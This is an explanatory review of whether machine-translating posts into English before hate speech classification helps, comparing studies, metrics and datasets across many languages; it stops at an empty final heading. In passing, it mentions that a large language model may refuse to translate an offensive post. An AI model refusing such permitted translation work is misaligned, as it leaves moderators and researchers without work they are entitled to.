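# Translating posts into English before hate speech detection: when it helps and when it hurts

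## How translate-then-classify works and what the alternatives are

Hate speech detection is the automatic identification of online posts that attack people for who they are. Platforms use it to choose which posts to remove or send to a human moderator, and researchers use it to measure how much hate speech circulates. It is usually done with a classifier, a model trained on thousands of hand-labelled posts, most of which are in English. Translate-then-classify works around the shortage of labelled posts in other languages by machine-translating a post into English and then running an English classifier on the translation. Some researchers call this method translate-test.

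### One post through the pipeline

The invented Spanish post "Los del norte son todos unos vagos" is mild, but it insults people for where they come from.

A language identifier first assigns the post a code, here "es" for Spanish, which the translation system uses to set the source language. A wrong code causes errors in every later step. Some services identify the language themselves. Perspective API, a free comment-scoring service from Google's unit Jigsaw, accepts a language code from the caller or detects the language. According to Google's API description, it returns an error if detection fails or the language is unsupported.

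Next, either a dedicated translation model, such as Meta's NLLB, or a general large language model translates the post into English. A good translation would be "Northerners are all lazy." But "vago" can also mean "vague", and a system that chose that sense would remove the insult before the post reached the classifier. A large language model may also refuse to translate an offensive post.

The English classifier then receives only the translation. It is typically a language model trained first on ordinary text and then on labelled English posts. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, say 0.62 for the post about northerners. That score usually does not mean there is a 62% chance that the post is hateful. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any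 real stream of posts.

The operator needs a threshold to turn the score into a decision. The pipeline flags the post at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, which Hartmann and colleagues give as an example of the ad hoc cut-offs used in this field. A threshold that suits posts written in English may not suit translated ones, because translation can raise or lower scores. Depending on its policy, the platform can delete a flagged post automatically or queue it for a moderator.

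### Why people build it

The main reason to translate posts into English is that English has the most labelled data. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. Fifty-five were in English. Italian and German had eight each, Hindi had two, and Bengali, Urdu, Polish and Ukrainian had one each. Datasets also differ in size. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), a study of 14 languages, used an English collection of 360,494 posts and a Malay one of 5,014.

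Before 2017, almost every hate speech dataset was in English, according to *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024), and English is the most common choice even among researchers in countries where it is not an official language. Even widely spoken languages can be neglected. For *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from nine editions of the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, a main venue for this research. More than 100 dealt with English and none with Urdu, which has 246 million speakers.

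The machine translation model NLLB handles about 200 languages, so one translation system and one English classifier can screen posts in languages that have no labelled examples. Translating into English also typically produces fewer errors than translating out of it. *Deep Learning Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Aluru, Mathew and colleagues, 2020), an early large comparison that included translation, chose English as the target partly for this reason.

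An operator who would rather not translate can look for a ready-made classifier that works directly in the original language. For years the default was Perspective API. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English), Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. Urdu, Bengali, Turkish, Persian and Tamil are missing. The service is still running in early December 2026, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will end on 31 December. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with migration, and it stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026, so a new project cannot start on the service.

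The open alternatives cover other sets of languages. Hartmann and colleagues describe Detoxify as the most used of them, and *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tests it alongside several others.

| Ready-made classifier | Languages | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 18, listed above | Closes on 31 December 2026 |
| Detoxify, multilingual version | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish | Open; trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments |
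| xlmr-large-toxicity-classifier | Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Ukrainian | Open; trained on the TextDetox 2024 dataset |
| distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-toxicity | 102 | Open; trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments |

The figure of 102 comes from the languages the underlying multilingual model covers, and nobody labelled toxic comments in all of them. Other options include OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, and the open-weight guard models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which take the definition of harmful content from a written policy in the prompt.

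### Hate speech, toxicity, offence and abuse

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. In *Understanding hate speech*, the United Nations uses a broad working definition that covers communication that attacks people, or describes them in pejorative or discriminatory terms, because of an identity factor such as religion, nationality, race or gender. It does not cover criticism of a state, a public official or a religious doctrine. The post about northerners is mild, but it meets this definition because it demeans people for their origin.

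Toxicity differs from hate speech in that it doesn't depend on the target's identity. Perspective API defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a conversation. Swearing at a stranger over a parking space is therefore toxic but not hate speech. A toxicity classifier may also give a low score to hate speech that is politely worded, such as a claim that some ethnic group is inferior. Perspective also offers an "identity attack" score, which is closer to a measure of hate speech.

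"Offensive" and "abusive" are looser still. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, treat both as umbrella terms for rude or profane language that include hate speech, and say that abuse carries a stronger element of intent. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of labelled tweets, instead uses "offensive" for content that is objectionable but *not* hateful. It classes "Venezuelans are useless" as hateful and "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" as offensive. It also counts attacks on political groups as hate, which a dataset limited to race, religion and gender would not.

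Many datasets blur these labels. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared six English datasets in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* and concluded that researchers use so many definitions for equivalent concepts that most public datasets are incompatible. Of the 135 datasets Wang and colleagues surveyed, 23 had no definition.

Whether the remark about spewing rubbish counts as a positive example depends on the study. Bokaei and colleagues keep only the hate speech label and count everything else as non-hate, so it would be a negative example. Aluru and colleagues removed posts with labels such as "offensive" or "abusive", so they would have dropped it. *Translate, then Detect* deliberately pools toxicity and hate speech datasets, so an insult like this could well be a positive example. That study's Amharic posts come from a hate speech dataset, its Hebrew posts from one for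 offensive language and its Spanish posts from one for toxicity. A performance gap between two languages may therefore come from the labels and have little to do with translation. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that conflating hate with offence can invalidate findings about hate speech. Comparing two methods on the same posts in one language is safer because both are scored against the same labels.

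### Four other ways to screen the same post

The most direct alternative is a classifier trained in the original language. For Spanish, developers collect posts, pay people to label them and train a model on the labeled posts. Its performance depends a good deal on whether the posts it screens come from the same source as its training data (in-distribution) or from elsewhere (out-of-distribution).

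Cross-lingual transfer uses labelled posts in one language to train a classifier for another, without translating anything. Developers start with a multilingual model such as mBERT or XLM-R, which has been trained on raw text in about a hundred languages. They train it further on the labelled posts, often in English, and then use it on the other language. They hope the model represents an insult in similar ways in both. The labelled posts don't have to be in English. Bokaei and colleagues trained a separate model on each of their 14 languages and tested each model on all 14.

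In translate-train, developers translate labelled English posts into Spanish and train a Spanish classifier on the translations, using the original labels. New posts then don't need translating, which saves time and money, but the classifier has been trained on machine-translated Spanish and has to classify Spanish written by people.

The newest option is to prompt a large language model to label the original post, which requires no training data. Kara-Isitt and colleagues, for instance, had five models label each post as hate, offensive or normal without showing them any examples.

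The right comparison depends on which of these alternatives the operator could use. Spanish has labelled data, ready-made classifiers and good translation, so all four are realistic. For a language with no labelled posts, the first is unavailable.

### Code-mixed and romanised posts

The example so far has been in one language with its standard spelling, but a lot of online writing mixes languages or has no standard spelling. Code-mixed text combines two or more languages in one post, as in "यह movie बहुत boring थी" ("this movie was very boring"), a Hindi sentence with two English words. Romanised text is typed in Latin letters, although its language normally uses another script. The Urdu for "how are you" might be typed as "aap kaise hain", "ap kese hen" or some other way, because romanised Urdu has no fixed spelling.

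Posts are often both romanised and code-mixed, like the Hindi post "yeh movie bahut boring thi". They cause problems at the first step of the pipeline, because an identifier that returns a single language code can't label them correctly. Labelled data is also scarce. Wang and colleagues found nine datasets of code-switched posts, all of which included English and six of which paired it with Hindi.

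### How to read the scores

Researchers compare these methods with a handful of measures that can disagree sharply. Suppose a pipeline screens 100 posts, 10 of them hateful, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here 6 + 84 out of 100, or 0.90. A program that flags nothing also scores 0.90, because it is right about all 90 harmless posts. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a program can detect hate speech.

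Precision and recall show the difference. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 6 of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the pipeline flags, here 6 of 10, or 0.60, compared with zero for the program that flags nothing.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.55 for the hateful class. The same formula gives 0.94 for the harmless class, with a precision of 84/88 and a recall of 84/90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.74, so the ten hateful posts count as much as the ninety harmless ones. The program that flags nothing scores 0 for the hateful class and 0.95 for the harmless class, a macro-F1 of 0.47, so a macro-F1 close to 0.5 can come from a system that detects no hate at all.

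Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. The pipeline flags 12% of posts and 10% are hateful, so random flagging at that rate would agree with the true labels on 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804 of them. The pipeline agrees on 0.90. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.804}{1 - 0.804} \approx 0.49$$

For the program that flags nothing, kappa is exactly 0.

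AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Ten hateful and ninety harmless posts make 900 pairs, and if the hateful post has the higher score in 765 of them, AUC is 0.85. Random scoring gives 0.5. You can't calculate AUC from the table above, because it records only which side of the threshold each post fell on. A pipeline can have an excellent AUC and still miss most hate speech if its threshold is too high.

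Ten hateful posts in a hundred is also a high rate. Tonneau and colleagues found that an average of 0.7% of tweets were hateful in random samples from a single day in September 2022. At that rate, if the same pipeline screened 10,000 posts with the same recall and false alarm rate, it would catch 42 of 70 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 662 harmless ones. Precision would fall from 50% to about 6%. A program that flagged nothing would be 99.3% accurate. AUC would stay the same, because it measures how often a hateful post scores higher than a harmless one, which doesn't depend on how common hateful posts are.

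## Translation compared with a classifier trained in the same language

An operator who already has a few thousand labelled Spanish posts can train a Spanish classifier on them, so translation is worth doing only if it outperforms direct classification. In most languages where researchers have compared the two, it doesn't. The main exceptions are German, French and Polish in a 2020 study, but those results come from small test sets and models that are now old.

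### Training on translations or using a ready-made classifier

Developers can build translate-then-classify in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both end with an English model reading a translated post.

One way to use translation is to translate the labelled Spanish posts into English, keep their labels and fine-tune an English language model on the translations. The same translator then translates new posts before the model classifies them. The model learns both what the Spanish annotators counted as hate speech and how the translator renders it in English. If the translator always turns a particular insult into the same odd phrase, the model can learn that the phrase signals hate.

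The other way is to leave the Spanish labels unused and send translations to a ready-made English classifier. That classifier was trained on posts written in English, its annotators may have defined hate speech differently, and its training data probably didn't include the odd phrase. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Reddit comments, trained a classifier on English comments and translated comments in other languages only at test time. This method had the best score on most test sets, although multilingual models came close in most cases. *Translate, then Detect* also reports that translation often outperforms the alternatives when no classifier fine-tuned on the language's own data is available.

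A good result for one method is therefore weak evidence for the other. Two older studies of translate-train, which translates in the opposite direction, suggest how much worse a classifier can perform when its training text differs from the test text. For *COLD* (2022), a dataset of offensive language in Chinese, researchers trained a detector on English comments translated into Chinese. It was 91% accurate on other translated comments but 60% accurate on posts written by Chinese speakers. For *KOLD* (2022), a Korean dataset, a classifier trained on Korean labels beat the same kind trained on translated English data by 13.7 points at recognising offensive comments. The wording of the translations explains only part of these gaps, because the English data also covered different topics and came from a different culture, and the Korean classifier was trained on data from the same distribution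 as the test set.

Fine-tuning on translated posts avoids most of this mismatch, because the training and test posts come from the same source and pass through the same translator. It also tests translation more fairly, because researchers can train a second model on the untranslated posts, with the same labels and split, and compare the two.

### Nine languages in 2020

Aluru and colleagues made this comparison with 16 datasets in nine languages. They pooled the datasets for each language and used 70% of the posts for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. They then compared four methods:

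- **Translation + BERT.** Google Translate turned every post into English, and the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a model pretrained only on English, on the results.
- **mBERT.** They fine-tuned BERT's multilingual counterpart on the original posts.
- **LASER + logistic regression.** LASER is a pretrained encoder that turns a sentence in any of its languages into a list of numbers. A simple statistical classifier then learned to separate hateful posts from harmless ones using those numbers.
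- **MUSE + CNN-GRU.** MUSE does the same for single words, placing words with similar meanings in different languages close together. A small neural network then read each post word by word.

The last three are forms of direct classification. The table below shows the macro-F1 scores with all the training data, ordered by the number of hateful posts in each language's pooled data. The last column compares translation with the best of the other three.

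| Language | Hateful posts | Translation + BERT | mBERT | LASER | MUSE | Translation's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 399 | 0.660 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.562 | +0.042 |
| Polish | 598 | 0.716 | 0.707 | 0.644 | 0.634 | +0.009 |
| German | 679 | 0.766 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.576 | +0.079 |
| Portuguese | 1,788 | 0.694 | 0.671 | 0.694 | 0.610 | −0.001 |
| Italian | 3,586 | 0.792 | 0.826 | 0.800 | 0.735 | −0.034 |
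| Spanish | 3,795 | 0.724 | 0.733 | 0.700 | 0.636 | −0.009 |
| Indonesian | 5,821 | 0.767 | 0.812 | 0.787 | 0.711 | −0.045 |

In Arabic, with 1,223 hateful posts, mBERT performed best. In English, which needed no translation, BERT and mBERT scored almost the same, at 0.714 and 0.710. BERT's large lead over mBERT in German is therefore probably due to mBERT performing poorly on that German data, rather than to BERT being a much better model in general.

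Translation's lead is largest in German, but the test set there had only about 136 hateful posts (a fifth of 679). The French test set had about 80 and the Polish one about 120. If each classifier flags about as many posts as are really hateful, then roughly three more correctly flagged hateful posts would have let mBERT match translation in Polish, and about seven more would have let LASER match it in French. In German, LASER would have needed more than twenty. The Polish result is therefore close to a tie, while the German one is harder to attribute to chance.

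Even so, the result covers only one kind of German hate speech. Both German datasets deal with refugees or foreigners, and 94% of the posts come from a single Facebook collection. A dataset with other targets might have produced a different ranking.

Aluru and colleagues also trained mBERT first on the labelled posts in the other eight languages and then on those in the target language. This raised its Spanish score to 0.738, widening its lead over translation, and gave a score of 0.837 in Arabic. Translation still scored highest in German, French and Polish, and the researchers recommended it for those languages when plenty of labelled data is available.

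### When there are only a few labelled posts

Aluru and colleagues also tested translation when labelled posts were scarce, repeating the experiment with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 training posts and averaging over five random samples at each size. LASER generally scored highest at these sizes, even though translation makes use of BERT's English pretraining. With 256 posts, LASER beat translation in all seven languages in the table, by between 0.005 in French and 0.176 in German.

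Translation scored only 0.472 in German with 256 posts. A program that flagged nothing would score 0.471 on the same data, so the classifier was detecting almost no hate speech. In Polish, mBERT scored 0.484, the same score as flagging nothing. The likely reason is that fine-tuning BERT adjusts about 110 million values, which is hard to do well with 256 examples, whereas LASER stays fixed and only the small classifier on top of it is trained.

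For an operator with a few hundred labels, these results favoured a fixed multilingual encoder over translation. LASER is old, though, and its lead may not carry over to current models. Rankings of methods from this period are also unstable. *Highly Generalizable Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022) found that MUSE with CNN-GRU, the worst method in every row of the table above, beat both LASER and mBERT in 8 of 11 languages. That study used different data and weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size and so gives more weight to classifying harmless posts correctly.

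### Tests against models built for one language

The 2020 comparison did not include a model pretrained only on the target language, which is often the strongest competitor. Such a model, for example a Dutch or Italian BERT, can use all its capacity for one language, whereas mBERT divides its capacity among 104.

In *Translation as a Bridge*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Rivetti (2025) compared translation with same-language classification in five languages. Rivetti translated each hate speech dataset into English with OPUS-MT, a family of open translation models, and fine-tuned an English BERT on the result. The control was a BERT of similar size, pretrained on the original language and fine-tuned on the untranslated text. The original-language model performed better in all five languages.

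| Language | Material | F1, translated | F1, original | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 15,875 lines from *South Park* | 0.862 | 0.875 | −1.3 |
| Bulgarian | 102,750 forum comments | 0.702 | 0.725 | −2.4 |
| Italian | 6,839 posts | 0.752 | 0.789 | −3.7 |
| Dutch | 3,765 written test cases | 0.929 | 0.983 | −5.4 |
| Chinese | 37,480 comments from *COLD* | 0.830 | 0.906 | −7.6 |

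The Chinese gap is the best supported. On a test set of about 3,750 comments, there were roughly 636 errors with translation and about 351 with the original text. The Dutch gap also looks large, but it comes from only about 377 test cases, with 20 errors with translation and 5 with the original text.

In Bulgarian, translation raised accuracy from 97.8% to 98.2% but lowered recall from 0.742 to 0.689, so the classifier using translated posts missed more hate speech.

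The Russian, Italian, Dutch and Bulgarian datasets are not clean samples of what a platform would screen for hate speech. *South Park* is an American series, so its Russian lines are presumably translations from English, and translating them back should be easier than translating a real Russian post. This may be why Russian lost least. Rivetti describes the Italian entries as translations from Arabic; if so, the "original" text had already been translated once. Native speakers wrote the Dutch test cases to probe hate speech classifiers, and the Bulgarian "hate" class includes comments that are merely rude or profane.

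Rivetti also trained each model with a single random seed and ran no significance tests, so the Russian and Bulgarian gaps could be partly chance. A better translator might have narrowed all five gaps. But translation did worse in all five comparisons, and its 3.7-point loss in Italian is close to the 3.4-point loss in the 2020 result, which used different data, translators and competing models.

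The thesis also covers five other language tasks, which helps show whether hate speech is unusually hard to translate. In Dutch, translation made almost no difference to judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, with an F1 of 0.928 translated and 0.929 in the original. Across all six tasks, Rivetti judged translation comparable or better in 57% of cases. Hate speech detection was one of the two tasks it suited least, which Rivetti attributes to lost idioms and cultural context. That explanation is plausible, but the thesis doesn't measure translation quality. The pattern also doesn't hold in Chinese, where translation lowered scores by 15.5 points on positive and negative posts, twice as much as on offensive ones.

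A 2023 comparison of German, Italian and Spanish posts also favoured leaving the text untranslated. The researchers built single-language, multilingual and translated datasets, so they could compare results with and without translation. XLM-R, a later and stronger multilingual model than mBERT, did best when trained on the three languages together. Translating posts and classifying them with DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, was a workable substitute when computing power was limited. An operator would have to weigh that saving in computing power against the resources needed to translate every incoming post.

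This weakens the case for translating German posts, but it doesn't directly overturn the 2020 result, since the data were different. Translation may have performed better in 2020 partly because mBERT was a weak baseline.

### A Telugu test with puzzling scores

Another 2025 comparison, *Code-Mixed Telugu-English Hate Speech Detection* (Kakarla and Bulusu Venkata, 2025), gives weak evidence for direct classification. It fine-tuned seven models on Telugu posts and then on Google translations of them. Hindi-Abusive-MuRIL, a model built for Indian languages and adapted to abusive text, did best both times, with a macro-F1 of 0.731 on the originals and 0.699 on the translations.

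The other models gave strange results. RoBERTa was pretrained on English, yet it scored 0.677 on the Telugu posts and only 0.383 on the English translations. Three models scored 0.334 after translation, the score a program would get by giving every post the same label when the two classes are equally common. Those three had classified only 37% to 44% of the original posts correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

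These failures also make Kakarla and Bulusu Venkata's claim that translation improved accuracy for most models misleading. By their figures, accuracy rose for five of the seven models, but three of those five only went from worse than chance to about 50%, by no longer distinguishing the posts at all. Macro-F1 rose for only two models, and neither came near the best one. The paper also captions both sets of results as translated, so a reader has to work out from the discussion which set is which. The fall of about three points for the best model fits the other studies, but it could not support a conclusion alone.

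### High scores without an untranslated control

A high score on translated posts doesn't show whether translation helped unless it can be compared with a score on the same posts untranslated. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (Usman, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports macro-F1 scores of 0.87 for English, 0.85 for Spanish and 0.81 for Urdu. Its design doesn't allow that comparison, so the scores aren't evidence that translation helped, even in Urdu, where the support looks strongest.

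The researchers collected 10,193 tweets: 3,834 in English, 3,197 in Urdu and 3,162 in Spanish. They used Google Translate to put each tweet into the other two languages, then merged originals and translations into one collection per language. The Urdu collection therefore contains original Urdu tweets as well as English and Spanish tweets translated into Urdu. The researchers did not report separate results for original and translated tweets.

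Each test set contains 2,039 tweets, a fifth of the collection. If they are random samples, about 69% of the tweets used for the "Urdu" score were originally written in English or Spanish. In that case, the score mainly measures how well a model classifies tweets machine-translated into Urdu, which is nearly the opposite of translating Urdu posts into English.

Usman and colleagues compare their best models with a support vector machine, an older classifier that here works from word counts. It scored 0.77 on the Urdu collection, against 0.81 for the large language model Qwen 2.5 72B. Both used the same mixture of original and translated text, so the gap reflects the choice of classifier. XLM-R scored only 0.36 on the Urdu collection, less than half the support vector machine's score, which raises doubts about how it was trained. The researchers also write that they trained the large language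 models on the entire dataset, which would include the test tweets, but elsewhere they describe giving the models only a few examples.

The study could have included a usable control simply by setting aside some of the 3,197 original Urdu tweets for testing and scoring them once in Urdu and once in English.

### Language family, script and dataset size

The results show no clear pattern by language, such as translation working better for languages close to English. German, a Germanic language, had the largest gain in 2020, but Dutch, which is just as close to English, lost 5.4 points in Rivetti's test, more than Russian or Bulgarian. The Romance languages also differed from one another in 2020, when translation led in French, tied in Portuguese and trailed in Spanish and Italian. Rivetti finds that Dutch gained most from translation over all six tasks, but hate speech was an exception.

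The evidence on script is thinner. Apart from Arabic, every language that Aluru and colleagues tested uses the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, where translation had its largest measured deficit. In Rivetti's test, the two languages in Cyrillic lost least from translation and Chinese lost most. But Chinese differs from Bulgarian in script, grammar, distance from English and the strength of its native model. With one dataset per language, nobody can tell which of these caused the difference.

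Dataset size seems a more promising explanation at first. Translation's three wins in 2020 were in the three languages with the fewest hateful posts, and its two clearest losses were in languages with thousands. Perhaps mBERT needed more examples in Polish or German than BERT needed in English.

That can't be the whole explanation, because removing training posts didn't turn the losses into wins. With only 256 training posts, translation still trailed mBERT in Italian and Indonesian, and it now trailed in German too. Rivetti's results don't fit the explanation either, since translation lost more on the small Dutch dataset than on the Bulgarian one, which is 27 times as large. The number of hateful posts in 2020 may have been a proxy for something else, such as the topic of the posts or how the annotators labelled them.

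Separating these explanations would require equal amounts of data in every language. In one of their experiments on cross-lingual transfer, Bokaei and colleagues drew 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts from each of their 14 languages and trained a single model on all of them. A test of translation could sample posts the same way, then train one model on the originals and another on their translations. That would rule out dataset size as an explanation. Separating language from topic and labelling would also require several datasets per language, or posts on the same subjects labelled under one set of rules.

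## Translation when the language has no labelled examples

In most of the comparisons above, the direct classifier was trained on labelled posts in the language it was screening. An operator who wants to screen Thai or Ukrainian posts may have none. The realistic alternatives to translation are then a ready-made classifier or one trained on labelled posts in another language. Translation usually outperforms ready-made classifiers, at least in the languages with trustworthy results, but nobody has fairly compared translation with training on a related language.

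### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

If developers train a classifier on part of a collection of Spanish tweets and test it on the rest, the test data are in-distribution because they share the training data's topics, slang, insults and labelling rules. Spanish comments from Wikipedia discussion pages would be out-of-distribution for the same classifier, even though they are in the same language.

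A change of language has the same effect. The model distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-toxicity was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. When it scores a Thai tweet, the platform, topics, labelling rules and possibly the language differ from those in its training data.

In the comparisons by Aluru and colleagues and by Rivetti, all the fine-tuned classifiers were tested in-distribution, on the same kind of data they were trained on, which is the easier test. An operator without labelled posts can't train such a classifier, so a fair comparison would set translation against classifiers tested out-of-distribution.

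### Seventeen languages in 2025

Early evidence came from studies of single languages. Eskelinen and colleagues (2023) studied Finnish in *Toxicity detection in Finnish using machine translation*, and Kobellarz and Silva (2022) studied comments translated from Portuguese into English in *Should we translate?* According to *Translate, then Detect*, both studies found cross-lingual transfer useful. But they predate the language models that now do much of the translating, and neither could show whether its result held for other languages.

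*Translate, then Detect*, by Bell, Sánchez and colleagues at Meta and two universities, is a much broader test. The researchers gathered ten datasets covering 17 languages, and kept only posts that people had both written and labelled. They compared three kinds of pipeline:

- **In-distribution classification.** A classifier read the original post, and its training data included the training portion of the same dataset. Seven languages had one.
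- **Out-of-distribution classification.** A classifier read the original post, but its training data came from elsewhere. Sixteen languages had one.
- **Translation.** A translation system put the post into English and a classifier that reads English scored the result. None of the classifiers had trained on translations.

All eight classifiers were open models that anyone can download. The translation systems were NLLB, three general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) and a version of Llama fine-tuned for translation. For each language, Bell and colleagues reported the highest AUC among pipelines of each kind.

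| Language | Test posts | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 5,000 | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 14,000 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| German | 3,398 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 21,000 | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Italian | 8,494 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Thai | 2,794 | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| French | 10,920 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 14,412 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
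| Spanish | 8,438 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 5,846 | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Amharic | 1,501 | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| Malayalam | 5,170 | – | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 6,000 | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 6,587 | – | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 6,000 | – | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 500 | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 6,728 | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Translation beat the best out-of-distribution classifier in 13 of 16 languages, often by a wide margin. In Ukrainian, it raised AUC from 0.64 to 0.85.

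Translation outperformed in-distribution classifiers in three of the seven languages (Amharic, Turkish and German). It matched them to two decimal places in French and Italian, and scored 0.01 lower in Spanish and 0.07 lower in Russian. These results are better for translation than those in Rivetti's tests, even though the English classifiers here were not trained on translated posts.

### Scores worse than chance

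The last six rows of the table are odd. Random guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, but every reported score for Malayalam, Telugu, Kannada, Tamil, Hebrew and Hindi is below that, which means toxic posts in those languages tended to get lower toxicity scores than harmless ones. Bell and colleagues do not discuss this.

Bad luck can't explain the Indian results. With about 6,000 comments, random scoring would give an AUC between roughly 0.485 and 0.515 in 19 out of 20 tests, but the direct classifier scored 0.38 in Malayalam.

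All five Indian test sets come from the dataset described in *MACD* (Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues, 2022), which contains 152,422 comments from the Indian social network ShareChat, 49% of them abusive. The labels seem sound, since pairs of annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 to 0.73 and multilingual models fine-tuned on the comments were 84% to 91% accurate.

The most likely explanation is that someone read the labels backwards. Toxicity datasets commonly use 1 for a toxic post and 0 for a harmless one. *Breaking the Silence* (2024), a later paper that used MACD, reports that the dataset uses 0 for abusive comments and 1 for the rest. Anyone who assumed the common coding would have measured how often a harmless comment scored higher than an abusive one, so a true AUC of 0.60 would appear as 0.40.

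Bell and colleagues don't say how they read the labels, so the reversal is an inference, but the results for each translation system support it. GPT-4o produced the best translations in nine of the first ten languages in the table. In all five Indian languages, the best system was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that came first in only one other language, Amharic. Reversed labels would produce this pattern, because the worst pipeline would appear to be the best.

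For the same reason, subtracting each score from 1 wouldn't correct the table. In Kannada, direct classification would then score 0.58 and translation 0.55, so translation would score lower instead of higher. But 0.55 would be the score of the worst translated pipeline, and the best one might have beaten 0.58. Correcting the table would require running the comparison again.

The Hebrew AUC of 0.44 is harder to explain. The 500 test tweets come from *Offensive Hebrew Corpus and Detection using BERT* (Hamad, Jarrar and colleagues, 2023), which doesn't specify which number stands for which label. With so few tweets, random scoring could easily give an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, so 0.44 is only just outside the range expected by chance.

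The Hebrew tweets are also unusually difficult. Hamad and colleagues found them by searching for 55 keywords, such as "terrorist", "Gaza" and "slaughter", so harmless tweets contain the same alarming words as offensive ones. Most of the offensive tweets are hateful or violent, and only about a tenth are labelled as insults or vulgar language, which toxicity classifiers detect best. Two Hebrew models trained on this collection were only 63% and 68% accurate. The same models were 60% and 57% accurate on these tweets when trained on a different Hebrew dataset, even though nothing had been translated.

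Four of translation's 13 wins are in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are among the six doubtful languages. Translation wins in nine of the other ten, all except Arabic. The main finding therefore still holds, but there is no reliable result for any Indian language.

These languages and Amharic are the seven with the least web text of the 17. Bell and colleagues' findings that translation helps more in better-resourced languages, and that language models make poor judges in low-resource ones, depend heavily on them, so the doubt extends to those findings too.

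### What translation was competing against

In seven of the nine remaining wins, the losing classifier was distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-toxicity. This is a small model that covers 102 languages, so it is a weak baseline.

Translation did less well against a stronger classifier. In Arabic and Spanish, the best out-of-distribution classifier was xlmr-large-toxicity-classifier, a larger model trained on labelled posts in both languages, though not from the test datasets. It beat translation by 0.03 in Arabic and lost by 0.03 in Spanish. Two languages are too few for a firm conclusion, but an operator should check whether such a classifier exists for their language before building a translation pipeline.

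Translation had one of its two largest leads in Ukrainian, at 0.21, but this was over the small model only. The larger classifier also covers Ukrainian, and its training data, TextDetox 2024, is the source of the Ukrainian test posts. It should therefore count as in-distribution by Bell and colleagues' definition, but they report no in-distribution score for Ukrainian.

The researchers also had many more translated pipelines to choose from. Five translation systems and four English classifiers make up to 20 combinations for each language, compared with one to three out-of-distribution classifiers. The researchers picked the combination that scored best on the test posts. An operator without labelled posts can't calculate those scores and has to guess which combination is best.

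To limit this advantage, Bell and colleagues repeated the comparison with distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-toxicity as the only classifier for translated posts, though they still picked the best translation system for each language. Translation did better in 12 of 16 languages instead of 13, so the choice of classifier doesn't account for most of the wins. That count still includes the six doubtful languages.

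An operator who can't test anything can still make a reasonable guess from these results. Among the ten languages with plausible scores and an out-of-distribution classifier, GPT-4o gave the best translations in all but Turkish. Toxic-bert, the original English version of Detoxify, classified the translations best in six languages, and Detoxify's multilingual version did in three more. Newer translation models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the specific pairing matters less than the finding that similar combinations performed best in most of these languages.

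Even a good guess about AUC doesn't help choose a threshold, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Without labelled examples, there is no way to tell how many harmless posts a given threshold would flag.

### Familiar comments and an implausible score

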